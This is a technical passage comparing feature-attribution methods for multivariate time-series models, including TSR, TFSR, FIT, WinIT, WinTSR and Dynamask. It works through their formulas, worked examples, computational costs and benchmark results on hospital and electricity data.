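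| Version | Oxygen, hours 1 / 2 / 3 | Blood pressure, hours 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the contribution | 0.1 / 2.0 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 1.0 |
| TSR, no threshold | 0.02 / 5.00 / 0.24 | 0.02 / 1.25 / 1.20 |
| TSR, median threshold | 0 / 5.00 / 0 | 0 / 1.25 / 0 |
| Feature grouping, both in one group | 0.04 / 6.25 / 1.44 | 0.04 / 6.25 / 1.44 |
| TFSR | 0.46 / 5.75 / 2.76 | 0.32 / 4.00 / 1.92 |

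TFSR ranks oxygen above blood pressure even at hour 3, because masking whole rows gives the two features' scores the same ratio at every time step. Changing the base method or masking value cannot correct this, because the problem comes from multiplying the time and feature scores.

Multiplying the time and feature scores discards information, so TFSR can produce the same map for two models that use opposite readings. For example, one model uses oxygen only in the morning and blood pressure only in the evening, and each of those readings contributes 1. Morning and evening each get a time-relevance score of 1, and each feature also scores 1, so all four cells get $1\times1=1$. A model that uses blood pressure only in the morning and oxygen only in the evening gets the same four values. For a table of 48 hours and 32 features, TFSR fills in 1,536 cells from only 80 scores.

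TFSR is still useful for finding out separately which hours mattered and which features mattered. Showing the two lists side by side is safer than multiplying them, since a table of products looks like evidence about individual cells. Masking a feature at all time steps also suits features that never change. Age, for example, has the same value in every column of the hospital table, so hiding it for one hour gives the network an 80-year-old patient whose age changes to the average for that hour and then returns to 80.

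A user could also use the two lists as a filter, masking single cells only where a high-scoring time step meets a high-scoring feature. Selecting ten hours and eight features would add 80 maps to the 80 that TFSR needs. A feature that matters at only one hour should usually pass the filter, because masking its whole row also hides that hour. This small extension of the published variants would need testing.

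### Counting the maps

For the hospital data, $T=48$ and $N=32$. If we skip a share α = 0.55 of the time steps and put the features in groups of four, the formulas give these counts. The last column assumes integrated gradients with 50 points on the path.

| Procedure | Relevance maps | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| TSR, no threshold | 1,584 | 79,200 |
| TSR, α = 0.55 | about 739 | about 37,000 |
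| Feature grouping, α = 0.55 | about 221 | about 11,000 |
| TFSR | 80 | 4,000 |

The formulas are approximate because they leave out the map of the unaltered series and don't round the number of time steps that pass the threshold to a whole number. When 22 hours pass the threshold, TSR with α = 0.55 needs 48 maps for the hours, 704 for the features and one for the unaltered series, or 753 in total.

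Ismail and colleagues state in their supplement that TFSR takes about as much computation as SmoothGrad. That is a fair estimate if the base method is the plain gradient, since TFSR then needs about 80 gradients and SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies needs 50. With integrated gradients as the base, TFSR needs 4,000.

Raising α reduces only the number of maps needed for the feature-relevance stage, so TSR always needs at least $T$ maps. This minimum hardly matters with 32 features, because most of the maps are for the features, but it matters for long series with few features. A ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 leads and 250 readings per second has 2,500 time steps. At α = 0.95, TSR needs 2,500 maps for the time steps and 1,500 for the features, so a higher threshold could remove at most 1,500 maps. Masking the time steps in separate blocks of ten would cut the 2,500 to 250. The WinTSR implementation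 in tslens has a setting for windows that span several time steps, but wider windows reduce the number of maps only if they do not overlap too much.

Forecasting several steps ahead multiplies the computation again, because a relevance map explains only one output. Islam and Fox tested an electricity model that reads five features over 96 hours and predicts the next 24, so explaining each forecast hour takes 24 sets of maps. With α = 0.55, each set has about 312 maps, and 50-point integrated gradients needs about 374,000 gradients in total for one series. Ablation and WinTSR avoid most of this extra computation, because one run of the model on a masked series returns all 24 forecast hours.

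### Measured runtimes

Islam and Fox timed eleven methods on a server with 16 GB of memory and one NVIDIA RTX graphics processor (GPU). For iTransformer, a recent transformer for forecasting, on the electricity data, TSR took 1,002 minutes, or almost 17 hours. WinTSR took 6.3 minutes and feature ablation 5.2. The paper's fuller table lists 1,004 minutes for the same TSR run and adds figures for plain integrated gradients. The times below are in minutes and come from that table. The last column divides TSR's time by that of its base method.

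| Data and model | Integrated gradients | Ablation | WinTSR | TSR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, DLinear | 2.29 | 1.83 | 1.9 | 176.3 | 77 |
| Electricity, MICN | 7.09 | 6.44 | 5.7 | 682.2 | 96 |
| Electricity, SegRNN | 2.84 | 2.64 | 2.5 | 725.4 | 255 |
| Electricity, iTransformer | 4.57 | 5.22 | 6.3 | 1,004 | 220 |
| Hospital, DLinear | 0.36 | 1.85 | 4.4 | 176.0 | 488 |
| Hospital, MICN | 0.85 | 6.92 | 7.4 | 476.2 | 560 |
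| Hospital, SegRNN | 0.77 | 3.82 | 5.9 | 373.3 | 484 |
| Hospital, iTransformer | 0.62 | 5.21 | 6.4 | 249.3 | 404 |

With the threshold, the cost formula predicts a ratio of about 312 for the electricity data and 739 for the hospital data. Without it, the formula gives 576 and 1,584. All eight measured ratios for these two datasets are below the predictions with the threshold, and the hospital ratios are higher than the electricity ratios, as the formula implies. On road traffic, which has the same dimensions as the electricity data, the ratios run from 113 to 331. The runtimes are compatible with a threshold that skips about half of the time steps, but they do not prove that α acted as a share, because fixed overheads could also lower the ratios.

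TSR is the slowest method in every row of Islam and Fox's table, for large and small networks alike. Even with the fast linear model DLinear, it took almost three hours on the electricity data. Islam and Fox report that WinTSR is 32 to 367 times faster than TSR. The run times in their table give a slightly narrower range, from 39 times for iTransformer on the hospital data to 368 for SegRNN on traffic. The gap is smallest on the hospital data, which has only two outputs to explain.

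Their TSR results omit the large model, CALF, a forecaster built on a pretrained language model. Integrated gradients alone took 17.7 minutes for CALF on the electricity data. If TSR took 220 times as long as integrated gradients, as it did for iTransformer, it would have needed about 65 hours for one trained model, and they trained each model three times.

Islam and Fox held back a tenth of each dataset for testing, which is about 2,300 hospital patients. If these runtimes cover all of them, TSR on iTransformer took 6.5 seconds per patient on average. A doctor asking about one prediction could wait that long, but at that rate a researcher who wants maps for 100,000 patients would wait about a week.

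### What batching can and cannot save

The masked copies of a series do not depend on each other, so the user can stack them and run them through the network together. The 37,000 gradients from the hospital example then take 37 batches of 1,000 instead of 37,000 separate calls. This can save a lot of time on a GPU, which is mostly idle when it processes one small series at a time. Code that loops over cells and calls the base method separately for each one loses this advantage unless it processes many patients at once.

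Batching does not reduce the arithmetic. Once the GPU is fully busy, doubling the batch size roughly doubles the time per batch. Memory also limits the batch size, because computing gradients requires storing the network's intermediate values for every series in the batch. Large models, for which TSR is slowest, reach that limit soonest. Islam and Fox ran all their methods on the GPU, so a user cannot expect to avoid the 17 hours just by switching from a CPU to a GPU.

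Some of the computation also has to run in sequence. TSR must score all the time steps before it selects which features to mask, so it needs at least two rounds whenever there is a threshold. TFSR's two lists can be scored independently, so all 80 of its masked copies can run in one batch. With either method, an LSTM still has to process the 48 hours of each series in order, however many series are in the batch.

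Permutation works poorly with stacking because it takes its replacement values from the batch. If the batch contains only masked copies of one patient's data, the replacement will nearly always be that patient's own reading, and the scores will be close to zero. Batches for permutation therefore need a realistic mix of patients.

### Choosing a threshold

When the NeurIPS reviewer asked for guidance on the threshold, Ismail and colleagues replied that α is an optimisation choice that controls computing time, and promised a more detailed discussion. The published supplement includes the cost formulas and the remark about anomaly detection, but no procedure for choosing α.

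The reply describes α as affecting only speed, but in the six-cell example the median threshold also erased the second-largest contribution from the map. How often this happens in real networks is unknown, because the paper reports no results for different values of α. Running the benchmark at several thresholds would have been an easy addition to the ablations the meta-reviewer suggested to Ismail and colleagues.

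The computing budget gives a starting point for the threshold. With a budget of $B$ maps, about $(B-T)/N$ time steps can pass it. For the hospital data and a budget of 400 maps, that is $(400-48)/32=11$ hours, or an α of about 0.77. A user can start with a high threshold and lower it without recomputing anything, because the time-relevance scores and the feature-relevance scores already computed remain valid. The user can add one time step at a time, in order of time relevance, and check whether the top of the ranking still changes.

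A linear model with integrated gradients allows an exact stopping rule. A cell's feature-relevance score cannot exceed the time-relevance score of its hour, so its final score cannot exceed the square of that time-relevance score. Suppose the user wants the two highest cells in the six-cell example. Hour 2 supplies scores of 5.00 and 1.25. The limit for hour 3 is $1.2^2=1.44$, which is above 1.25, so the user has to check it. Its best cell scores 1.20, so the top two stay the same. The limit for hour 1 is 0.04, so the user can skip it. In a nonlinear network, the rule is only a rough guide.

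The planned test of the map also limits how high α can be. If the test removes the top 15% of cells, as the largest test by Islam and Fox does, then at least 15% of cells need a score above zero. With α = 0.9, only 5 of the 48 hours pass, which leaves at most 160 cells with positive scores. The top 15% is 230 cells, so at least 70 of them would come from cells tied at zero, and the result would depend partly on how the software breaks ties.

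Lowering α cannot recover every missing cell. Suppose a network outputs $(x_1-x_2)^2$, the squared difference between two readings at the same hour, and both readings equal 1. With integrated gradients and zero as both the reference and the masking value, the base map is zero. Masking the whole hour leaves the difference at zero, so the map stays the same and the time-relevance score is zero. Masking $x_1$ alone raises the output to 1 and changes the map, giving $x_1$ a feature-relevance score of 1. With any positive threshold, the method skips this hour. Removing the threshold does not help, because the final score is the product of the two scores, $1\times0=0$. A user who suspects that a network compares readings this way, such as systolic and diastolic pressure, should look at the feature-relevance scores before multiplying them.

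## Scoring by the change in the model's output

Feature ablation scores a cell by how much masking it changes the prediction, so unlike TSR, it needs no base method. FIT, WinIT and WinTSR refine this idea, and differ in what they mask, what they replace it with and how they turn the change into a score. None of these methods needs gradients, so they also work when the user can query the network but can't access its internals.

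### FIT and the latest change in the prediction

Feature Importance in Time (FIT) suits a network that updates its prediction at every time step, such as a monitor that recalculates a patient's risk each hour. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed it to find which of the newest readings explain the latest change in the prediction. Write $p(y\mid X_{1:t})$ for the predicted probabilities after time step $t$. The score of feature $i$ is

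$$I_{i,t}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{1:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{1:t-1})\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{1:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{1:t-1},x_{i,t})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $Q$ is from another distribution $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are the same. The first term of the score is the total change since the previous time step. The second is the part of that change that remains unexplained when the network gets a new reading only for feature $i$.

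If a patient's risk rises from 20% to 60% in an hour, the first term is 0.38. The table shows scores for three readings, each with an invented risk.

| Only new reading | Predicted risk | Unexplained change | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 50% | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Temperature | 20% | 0.38 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 10% | 0.75 | −0.37 |

Oxygen explains nearly all of the rise. Blood pressure gets a negative score because, by itself, it would have lowered the predicted risk. A reading that fully explains a fall in risk also scores above zero, so the sign doesn't show whether a reading raised the risk.

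To hide the other new readings, FIT trains a generator, a second network that learns from past series which values are likely to come next. The generator accounts for correlations between features and for the reading that FIT kept. FIT draws several sets of values for the hidden readings from the generator, runs the network being explained on each set and averages the predictions.

This makes the replacements realistic, but it can give credit to a reading that the network ignores. Suppose a network uses mean blood pressure but not systolic pressure. If FIT keeps only a low systolic reading, the generator will usually fill in a low mean pressure as well. The network then predicts a high risk, and FIT credits systolic pressure. Menadjiev and colleagues make the general point that independent replacements isolate what the model uses, while conditional ones also credit information that features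 share. A user who wants to audit the network therefore needs independent replacements.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated series in which the label switches on at the first spike in one of three features. FIT's area under the precision-recall curve, without the score weighting of the 2020 benchmark, was 0.866. Occlusion with random values reached 0.894, and a version that draws replacements from the feature's own recorded values reached 0.932.

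FIT did much better on series that move between hidden states, where a different feature drives the outcome in each state. It scored 0.171, and the next best method, integrated gradients, scored 0.041. However, the answer key counted the driving feature as important only at the moment of the switch, which favors methods that look for changes, as FIT does. The other methods often found the right feature but kept it highlighted for as long as the state lasted. This was not clearly a mistake, since the outcome depended on that feature throughout the state.

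On MIMIC-III, Tonekaboni and colleagues removed each patient's 50 highest-scored readings and measured the drop in AUC, which is the chance that the network ranks a patient who dies above one who survives. Removing the readings chosen by FIT lowered the AUC by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for occlusion and 0.056 for integrated gradients. But they ran this test on the patients whose risk had changed most, which is again the case FIT is designed for. In a second task, predicting treatments such as ventilation, Gradient SHAP did better than FIT (0.072 against 0.050).

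*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* criticises FIT because its maps jump between five-minute steps, although patients' readings usually change smoothly. The paper suggests that FIT's step-by-step KL score may be the cause, which seems likely because the score is close to zero whenever the prediction stays the same. A smooth map would be wrong for FIT, which measures changes in the prediction, but FIT's maps will be of little use to a doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk has been high all night.

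### WinIT and delayed effects

FIT compares predictions only at the time step of the new readings. If a spike at 2 a.m. triggers an alarm at 4 a.m., the prediction does not change at 2 a.m., so the spike scores zero. At 4 a.m. the network raises the alarm whichever new reading FIT keeps, because the spike is already in the past. Every feature at 4 a.m. therefore gets full credit. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledged that delayed effects would require an extension.

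Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, supplied one. Their method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), hides a feature over a whole stretch, from time step $a$ to the time $b$ of the prediction, and measures the change in the predicted probabilities. Call this change $D_i(a,b)$. The score of the single reading at $a$ is the difference between two such changes:

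$$I_i(a,b)=D_i(a,b)-D_i(a+1,b)$$

For the newest reading, where $a=b$, the score is $D_i(b,b)$. WinIT then averages a reading's scores over the predictions made in the $N$ time steps starting at $a$.

In the alarm example, let the spike raise the probability at 4 a.m. by 0.8. Hiding the feature from 1 to 4 a.m. removes the alarm, and so does hiding it from 2 to 4 a.m., so both changes are 0.8. Hiding it from 3 a.m. leaves the spike in place and changes nothing. Subtracting gives 0 for 1 a.m., 0.8 for 2 a.m. and 0 for the later readings. (The formula in the paper sums the change over both classes, which doubles these figures.)

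Hiding the whole stretch also prevents later readings, which are often similar, from giving away the missing one.

For any one prediction, a feature's scores over a stretch add up to the change from hiding the whole stretch, because the terms in between cancel. This is a limited form of completeness. The individual scores can still mislead. Suppose one reading raises a prediction by 0.3 and the next lowers it by 0.3. Hiding both changes nothing, and hiding only the later one changes the prediction by 0.3, so the earlier reading gets $0-0.3=-0.3$ and the later one gets 0.3. A ranking from highest to lowest would put the earlier reading at the bottom even though both mattered equally.

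Leung and colleagues moved the label in the spike data two time steps later to test delayed effects. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Method | Immediate label | Delayed label |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion, random values | 0.187 | 0.005 |
| Occlusion, recorded values | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |

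FIT ranked the spike 168th on average in the delayed version. The results of the two gradient-based methods barely changed because these methods can trace a prediction back to earlier inputs. However, integrated gradients also highlighted later spikes that had no effect.

WinIT's performance rose until the window covered three time steps, just enough to include the delay, and then stayed level. It followed the same pattern on MIMIC-III, so the exact length may not matter much once the window is long enough. Computing time grows in proportion to the window's length. With a window of 10 hours, removing each patient's top 50 readings cut AUC by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients favoured recent readings, probably because of vanishing gradients in the recurrent network. WinIT spread its choices more evenly over the 48 hours.

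In a much smaller test, WinIT missed an effect it should have found. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* applied FIT and WinIT to models with two successive readings. Both methods correctly gave the first reading a score of zero when it had no direct effect on the forecast, including in a case where the gradient methods wrongly gave it a nonzero score. But they also gave it zero when the forecast was $\beta x_2+\gamma x_1$, which depends directly on the first reading. FIT's zero follows from its design, because $x_1$ is no longer new when the model makes the forecast. WinIT's zero is harder to explain, since hiding both readings should usually have a different effect from hiding only the second. The cause may be how WinIT was set up for the test rather than its formula.

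If a network makes only one prediction, after 48 hours, FIT can score only the readings of the last hour. WinIT can score earlier readings, but only those within its window, so scoring the whole record requires a 48-hour window.

### WinTSR

WinTSR (Windowed Temporal Saliency Rescaling), which Islam and Fox introduced in 2024 and revised in 2025, keeps TSR's two stages but measures both in the output. It masks each time step, then each cell, and multiplies the two changes:

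$$R_{i,t}=\big|S_c(X)-S_c(X_{[(i,t)\to v]})\big|\times\big|S_c(X)-S_c(X_{[t\to v]})\big|$$

The first factor is the size of the ordinary ablation score. The second gives more weight to cells in important time steps, and WinTSR normalises it before multiplying the two. WinTSR takes about as long to run as ablation.

Scoring by the change in the output instead of the change in the map gives a different result even for a linear model. The table applies the formula to the six-cell example used earlier for TSR, with a masking value of zero and no normalisation. Over the three hours, oxygen contributed +0.1, +2.0 and −0.2 to the prediction, and blood pressure contributed −0.1, −0.5 and +1.0.

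| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from masking the hour | 0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Oxygen, WinTSR | 0 | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| Blood pressure, WinTSR | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Blood pressure at hour 3 now ranks second, as it does in the base map, but TSR ranked blood pressure at hour 2 above it. However, the two contributions at hour 1 cancel, so masking that hour doesn't change the output and both cells score zero. If oxygen had contributed +2.0 and blood pressure −2.0, WinTSR would still give zero to both, though they would be two of the strongest readings in the record. Ablation would give both nonzero scores. TSR with integrated gradients avoids this problem because it adds up absolute changes in the map.

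### Electricity, traffic and hospital data

Islam and Fox compared WinTSR with ten other methods: ablation, occlusion with recorded values, permutation, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, WinIT, TSR and three methods that learn masks. They did not include FIT. They used the same electricity, traffic and hospital data as in the runtime measurements above, and tested the methods on five networks, one of which, CALF, is built on a language model.

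The methods were ranked on two measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction moves when the top-scored cells are removed, and sufficiency is how far it moves when only those cells are kept. A good map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Each score is averaged over the top 5%, 7.5%, 10% and 15% of cells. WinTSR came first on all three datasets, with an average rank of 1.4 on both the electricity and traffic data and 2.4 on the hospital data. Plain ablation came second overall.

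On the hospital data, TSR's two measures disagree. The table leaves out CALF, which has no TSR results.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TSR | 0.79 to 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| WinTSR | 0.48 to 0.56 | 0.32 to 0.47 |

Removing the cells that TSR ranks highest changes the prediction a lot, and so does keeping only those cells. The top cells are therefore necessary for the prediction but not sufficient. For example, suppose a network multiplies two readings that both equal 1, and a map ranks one at the top and the other near the bottom. Removing the top reading changes the output from 1 to 0, and so does keeping only that reading.

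TSR's multiplication may contribute to this, because it favours whole hours. The top 5% of the hospital table is 77 cells, which is less than two and a half hours of readings if the cells are adjacent. In the one patient that Islam and Fox plotted for several methods, TSR selected readings from the last 12 hours, while WinTSR and ablation also selected some from the first 12.

The pattern persisted when Islam and Fox retrained one network, iTransformer, on shorter records. With 24 hours of hospital data, TSR scored 0.87 on comprehensiveness and 0.93 on sufficiency, while WinTSR scored 0.59 and 0.63. The pattern did not appear on electricity data with the same look-back window, where TSR scored much lower than WinTSR on comprehensiveness (7.81 against 17.9) and nearly the same on sufficiency (21.5 against 20.7).

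Islam and Fox describe the hospital figures as drops in AUC, but the network that Leung and colleagues trained on similar data started at an AUC of 0.81 and could not fall by 0.95. The published figures are probably on some other scale, so they should not be read as lost accuracy. For CALF, WinTSR scored 0.85 on comprehensiveness and 0.83 on sufficiency, so removing a small share of the cells had about the same effect as removing nearly all the others. This suggests that CALF reacts strongly to almost any mask.

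The comparison comes from the paper that introduced WinTSR, as do the choices of networks, masking values and settings for the rival methods. The tests also measure how far masking moves the output, which is what WinTSR and ablation compute. Ablation's second place is easier to trust, and is a reason to try that simple method before anything more elaborate.

TSR did better in an outside comparison. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested TSR and WinIT with five networks on two intensive-care datasets. On a comprehensiveness measure, TSR scored between 0.037 and 0.071, WinIT between 0.020 and 0.032, and random maps below 0.01. TSR also beat integrated gradients on every network. Yeo, Kang and colleagues were promoting their own method but had no stake in how the others ranked.

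But they had to adapt WinIT because their hospital records list irregular events instead of hourly values. Their version deletes readings and uses no generator. WinIT also did well on a separate measure of how well the top-scored readings matched signs of organ failure, and had the best precision-recall score on two of the five networks. The main comparison does not report sufficiency, on which TSR did badly in Islam and Fox's tests.

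### Two readings, either of which is enough

Shrikumar and colleagues found that ordinary masking can underestimate the importance of redundant inputs. Most of these newer methods share this weakness, and a better masking value cannot fix it. Suppose a network predicts a 90% risk if either systolic or mean blood pressure is low, and a 10% risk otherwise. If both are low at 3 a.m., replacing only one with a normal value leaves the risk at 90%, so ablation gives each reading a score of zero.

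The table adds a second case, in which the network uses only systolic pressure and raises the alarm if either of the last two readings is low. The FIT and WinIT scores assume that the generator fills hidden readings with normal values. FIT's scores are KL divergences, so their sizes can't be compared with those of the other scores.

| Method | Systolic and mean pressure at 3 a.m. | Systolic pressure at 3 and 4 a.m. |
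|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| FIT | 1.76 and 1.76 | 1.76 and 0 |
| WinIT | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 |
| WinTSR | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

WinIT solves the second case because it hides both hours together, but it assigns the entire score to the earlier reading. It fails in the first case because it hides one feature at a time. WinTSR also gives a score of zero in the first case. Masking the whole of 3 a.m. lowers the risk by 0.8, but masking either cell alone changes nothing, so the product of the two effects is zero.

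FIT succeeds in the first case because it keeps one reading and hides the rest. Either reading alone reproduces the full rise from 10% to 90%, so each gets the full score of 0.8, and the total is twice the actual change. But if the risk rises only when a patient has both a fever and low blood pressure, neither reading alone reproduces the rise, so FIT can give both a score of zero, while ablation gives each the full 0.8.

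*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests how attribution methods handle redundancy by constructing two features that each produce the same output alone as they do together. An explanation should then divide the output equally between them. Ablation assigns none of the output to either feature, while FIT assigns the full output to each.

Masking systolic and mean pressure together recovers the missing 0.8. Both FIT and WinIT can score groups of features, but the user has to know which features to group. WinTSR's time-relevance scores can help identify redundant readings. If masking a whole hour changes the output a lot but masking any single cell in it does not, the hour probably contains redundant readings. The user can see this only by looking at the two factors before multiplying them.

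### Single readings or stretches of time

Redundancy over time also underlies the objection in *EXCODER* that scores for single time points can obscure what a network detects across a stretch of time. In an extreme case, a network raises an alarm when the average of five successive readings exceeds 0.5, and all five equal 1. Replacing one reading with zero lowers the average to 0.8, so the alarm still sounds. Replacing three lowers it to 0.4 and stops the alarm. Ablating one reading at a time therefore gives each a score of zero, even though the network uses only these readings.

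Windowed masking detects such a pattern but may describe it badly. WinIT hides the last reading, then the last two, then the last three, and the alarm stops at the third step. The subtraction therefore gives the middle reading all the credit and the other four none, although all five matter equally. Masking the block and reporting one score for it would be more accurate. Leung and colleagues showed that hiding longer stretches helps to find important single readings, but not that people understand the resulting map. They hoped to move on to methods that identify patterns and trends.

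*EXCODER* turns each stretch of 25 time steps into a code from a learned vocabulary and trains a classifier on the codes. Ordinary attribution methods then score codes instead of time points. To test the scores, *EXCODER* measures how much faster a classifier's performance falls when the top-scored parts are removed instead of random ones. By this measure, the codes gave the best result on vibration data from machine tools, but networks reading the raw series did best on electrocardiograms and welding data.

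Different attribution methods agreed more closely on codes. On electrocardiograms, their average similarity was 0.90 with one kind of code and 0.71 for a comparable network on the raw series. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the methods are right. The authors did not test TSR or WinIT, so they have argued, but not measured, that their criticism of point scores applies to those methods. The approach also requires a new classifier, so it cannot explain one that a hospital already uses.

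The temporal islands method of Yeo and colleagues, from November 2026, works on a trained network. A second model, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild the network's internal activity from a dictionary of 1,280 recurring patterns. Each pattern has a short list of variables and up to four bell-shaped time windows, called islands. A selector then picks the islands that matter for a patient's prediction. Instead of dozens of separate cells, a doctor might see a pattern such as shock that needs drugs to support blood pressure, and the hours when it was active.

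This method had the highest comprehensiveness on four of the five networks, scoring 0.097 on one of them against TSR's 0.062. On the fifth, it scored 0.016 and TSR scored 0.071. The paper attributes the low score to the network mixing information from different variables too thoroughly for the dictionary to separate. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of a sample of 30 pattern labels, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5.

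Yeo and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Without the short lists of variables, comprehensiveness fell by 58 to 75%. Removing the islands and the grouping of variables by organ system hardly affected comprehensiveness, but made the patterns much harder to read. The share of patterns that stayed within one organ system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. Limiting each pattern to a single island reduced comprehensiveness, so the time windows have some effect on it.

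A language model rated the reasoning about clinical concepts higher in written explanations based on the patterns than in those based on single cells. But much of that advantage came from the labels attached to the patterns, and without them the pattern-based explanations were no longer clearly better.

Methods that score stretches must also choose what to put in place of a hidden stretch. Menadjiev and colleagues replace a missing part of a heartbeat with a generated curve that resembles a real one. On synthetic series, their explanations scored 0.872 for faithfulness when the test used generated replacements of this kind, and −0.184 when it used a neutral filler.

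## Learning a mask for each prediction

Ablation hides one cell at a time, so it misses readings that can substitute for each other. Trying every combination is impossible, because a record of 192 cells has $2^{192}$ of them. Mask-learning methods search the combinations by optimisation. They give each cell a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 usually keeps the reading and 0 replaces it. They adjust all the values together to hide as much of the table as possible while preserving the prediction, and the finished mask is the relevance map.

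Researchers first used such masks on photographs. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) adapted them to multivariate series in a method called Dynamask.

### Hiding a reading behind its neighbours

Dynamask replaces a reading with a mixture of values that the same feature takes at nearby time steps. Write $m_{i,t}$ for the mask value of a cell. Two of the three operators fade the reading into an average $\mu_{i,t}$:

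$$x^{M}_{i,t}=m_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}+(1-m_{i,t})\,\mu_{i,t}$$

In the fade to moving average, $\mu_{i,t}$ is the mean over the time steps from $t-W$ to $t+W$. The fade to past average uses only $t-W$ to $t$, which suits forecasting. The third operator is a Gaussian blur over time, which gets wider as the mask value falls:

$$x^{M}_{i,t}=\frac{\sum_{s}x_{i,s}\,e^{-(t-s)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{s}e^{-(t-s)^2/2\sigma^2}},\qquad \sigma=\sigma_{\max}(1-m_{i,t})$$

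The table applies them to the third of four hourly heart rates, 82, 84, 130 and 126, with $W=1$ and $\sigma_{\max}=1$.

| Operator | $m=1$ | $m=0.5$ | $m=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 130 | 125 | 114 |
| Fade to moving average | 130 | 122 | 113 |
| Fade to past average | 130 | 119 | 107 |

Even at $m=0$ the replacement contains part of the original reading, and 114 is still a fast heart rate. If the heart rate had been 130 all night, all three operators would leave it at 130. Hiding it would then not change the prediction, so a mask that hides as much as possible would give it a score of zero, however heavily the network relied on it. The same goes for a patient's age.

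The choice among the three operators seems to matter less. On simulated series that switch between two states, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that masks from different operators agreed on 80 to 85% of cells.

### Fitting the mask

The quantity to minimise has three parts:

$$L(M)=L_{\text{error}}+\lambda_a L_{\text{size}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{time}}$$

The error term compares the prediction for the altered series $X^M$ with the prediction for the original series $X$. It is the squared difference for a forecast and the cross-entropy, $-\sum_c S_c(X)\ln S_c(X^M)$, for a classifier. The cross-entropy is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

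The size term fixes the share $a$ of cells to keep. It sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a target list $r_a$, made of zeros followed by a share $a$ of ones:

$$L_{\text{size}}=\big\|\,\mathrm{sort}(M)-r_a\big\|^2$$

For a table of six cells with $a=\tfrac13$, the target is $(0,0,0,0,1,1)$. A mask with the sorted values $(0,0,0.1,0.2,0.8,0.9)$ has a penalty of $0.01+0.04+0.04+0.01=0.10$. A mask with $\tfrac13$ in every cell has a penalty of $4\times\tfrac19+2\times\tfrac49=1.33$. The values add up to 2 in both masks, so a penalty on their sum, the usual way to keep a mask small, would be the same for both. The sorted penalty pushes the two highest values toward 1 and the other four toward 0. It doesn't depend on which cells hold the high values, so the error term determines that.

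The time term, $\sum_{i,t}|m_{i,t+1}-m_{i,t}|$, penalises scores that jump from one time step to the next. It is optional, and Crabbé and van der Schaar switched it off for their hospital data.

Gradient descent starts with every mask value at 0.5. At each step, the program builds the altered series, runs the network, computes the gradient of the total loss with respect to the mask values, and adjusts them to lower the loss. The network's weights stay fixed. Over about 1,000 steps, the weight $\lambda_a$ on the size term grows by a factor of 100 or 1,000. The error term therefore dominates early on and raises the mask values of the cells that matter, while the size term dominates later and pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

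### Keeping the prediction or destroying it

The mask that best preserves a prediction does not always keep the largest contributions. In the six-cell linear model used earlier, oxygen contributes +0.1, +2.0 and −0.2 over three hours and blood pressure contributes −0.1, −0.5 and +1.0, for a total of 2.3. If hidden cells become zero and the mask may keep only two, keeping the two largest contributions gives a prediction of 3.0. Keeping oxygen at hours 1 and 2 gives 2.1, which is much closer to 2.3. The best mask therefore keeps a reading that contributes 0.1 and hides one that contributes 1.0, because the hidden negative contributions offset most of the 1.0.

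Dynamask has a deletion variant that searches for the cells whose replacement changes the prediction most. In this example, it selects the two cells with the largest contributions.

The variants also treat redundant readings differently. In the earlier example, where either low systolic or low mean blood pressure is enough to raise the alarm, a preserving mask needs to keep only one reading, and the choice may be arbitrary. A deleting mask has to remove both, so both get a high score, which they would not under ablation. A user should therefore report which variant produced a map.

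Neither variant gives signed scores or a complete attribution. A mask value of 0.8 doesn't mean that a reading accounts for 80% of the predicted risk, and it doesn't show whether the reading raised or lowered that risk.

### Mask information and entropy

Crabbé and van der Schaar also proposed two measures of how much a mask highlights and how clearly. For a set of cells $A$, the mask information is

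$$I_M(A)=-\sum_{(i,t)\in A}\ln(1-m_{i,t})$$

and the mask entropy is

$$E_M(A)=-\sum_{(i,t)\in A}\big[m_{i,t}\ln m_{i,t}+(1-m_{i,t})\ln(1-m_{i,t})\big]$$

Information grows as mask values approach 1. Entropy is highest when they are all 0.5 and zero when each is exactly 0 or 1. The paper's example compares two sets of ten cells. In the first, three cells have the value 0.9 and seven have 0. In the second, all ten have 0.5. Both sets have an information of about 6.9, but the entropy is 0.98 for the first and 6.93 for the second. The first set singles out three cells as important, while the second does not distinguish between the ten.

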